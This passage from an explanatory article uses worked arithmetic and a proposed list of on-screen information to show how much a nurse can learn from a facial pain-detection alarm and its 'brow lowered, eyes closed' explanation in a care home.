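The explanation helps only if it appears more often with true alarms than with false ones. If "brow lowered, eyes closed" accompanied 60% of both, the nurse would still have a 50% chance of finding pain. If it accompanied 60% of true alarms and 30% of false ones, 96 true alarms and 48 false ones would have that explanation, so the chance would rise to 67%.

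Estimating those percentages takes more people than most pain datasets have. Suppose developers examine one false alarm from each of 30 people and the explanation appears in 9 of the 30 alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false alarms with that explanation runs from about 17% to 48%. Even if the 60% for true alarms were exactly right, the nurse's chance of finding pain could be from about 56% to 78%.

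A separate check would help more. If the nurse assessed each resident after an alarm with a method that was also 80% sensitive and specific, and her errors were independent of the system's, 128 true alarms and 32 false ones would remain, so four in five would be right. Looking again at the same lowered brow is not an independent check, because whatever caused the software's error may mislead her too. She would learn more from the resident's breathing, guarding of a limb or reaction to gentle movement. However, she would also dismiss 32 residents who were in pain, in addition to the 40 the system missed.

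### What to show with "brow lowered, eyes closed"

A nurse who reads "brow lowered, eyes closed" can look at the resident to check whether the description is right. She may find that the resident is asleep, or that the software misclassified a blink as closed eyes. If the system bases its score only on the listed movements, she also knows what led to the score.

The nurse cannot tell from the explanation whether the resident is in pain. The resident's brow may always be low, or she may dislike the taste of her lunch. The nurse also cannot tell where it hurts, how badly, or what would help. If the resident's face rarely shows pain, a report of no signs is not evidence of comfort.

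The screen should therefore give her more than the two movements:

- **The recording:** a short clip with its time, and a warning if the software could not find the face or part of it was hidden.
- **The situation:** what was happening, such as a meal or a transfer from bed to chair, shown separately from the score.
- **The resident's usual face:** a clip from a time when someone who knows her well judged her to be comfortable.
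- **The meaning of the score:** whether the developers trained the model on patients' own ratings, observers' ratings, heat levels or PSPI.
- **The track record:** how often alarms with this explanation were right, how many people that figure is based on, and which groups the developers did not test.
- **The next check:** a reminder to look for signs of pain outside the face.

In the US, the labelling of products of the same type as PainChek must already include some of this information, such as which groups the product wasn't tested on. But a nurse answering an alarm at night is unlikely to check the labelling.

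Staff could build the track record themselves by recording what they find after each alarm. They would also need to assess some residents when no alarm has sounded. In the example above, about 6% of the checks that raise no alarm involve pain, and staff would miss those cases if they followed up only on alarms.
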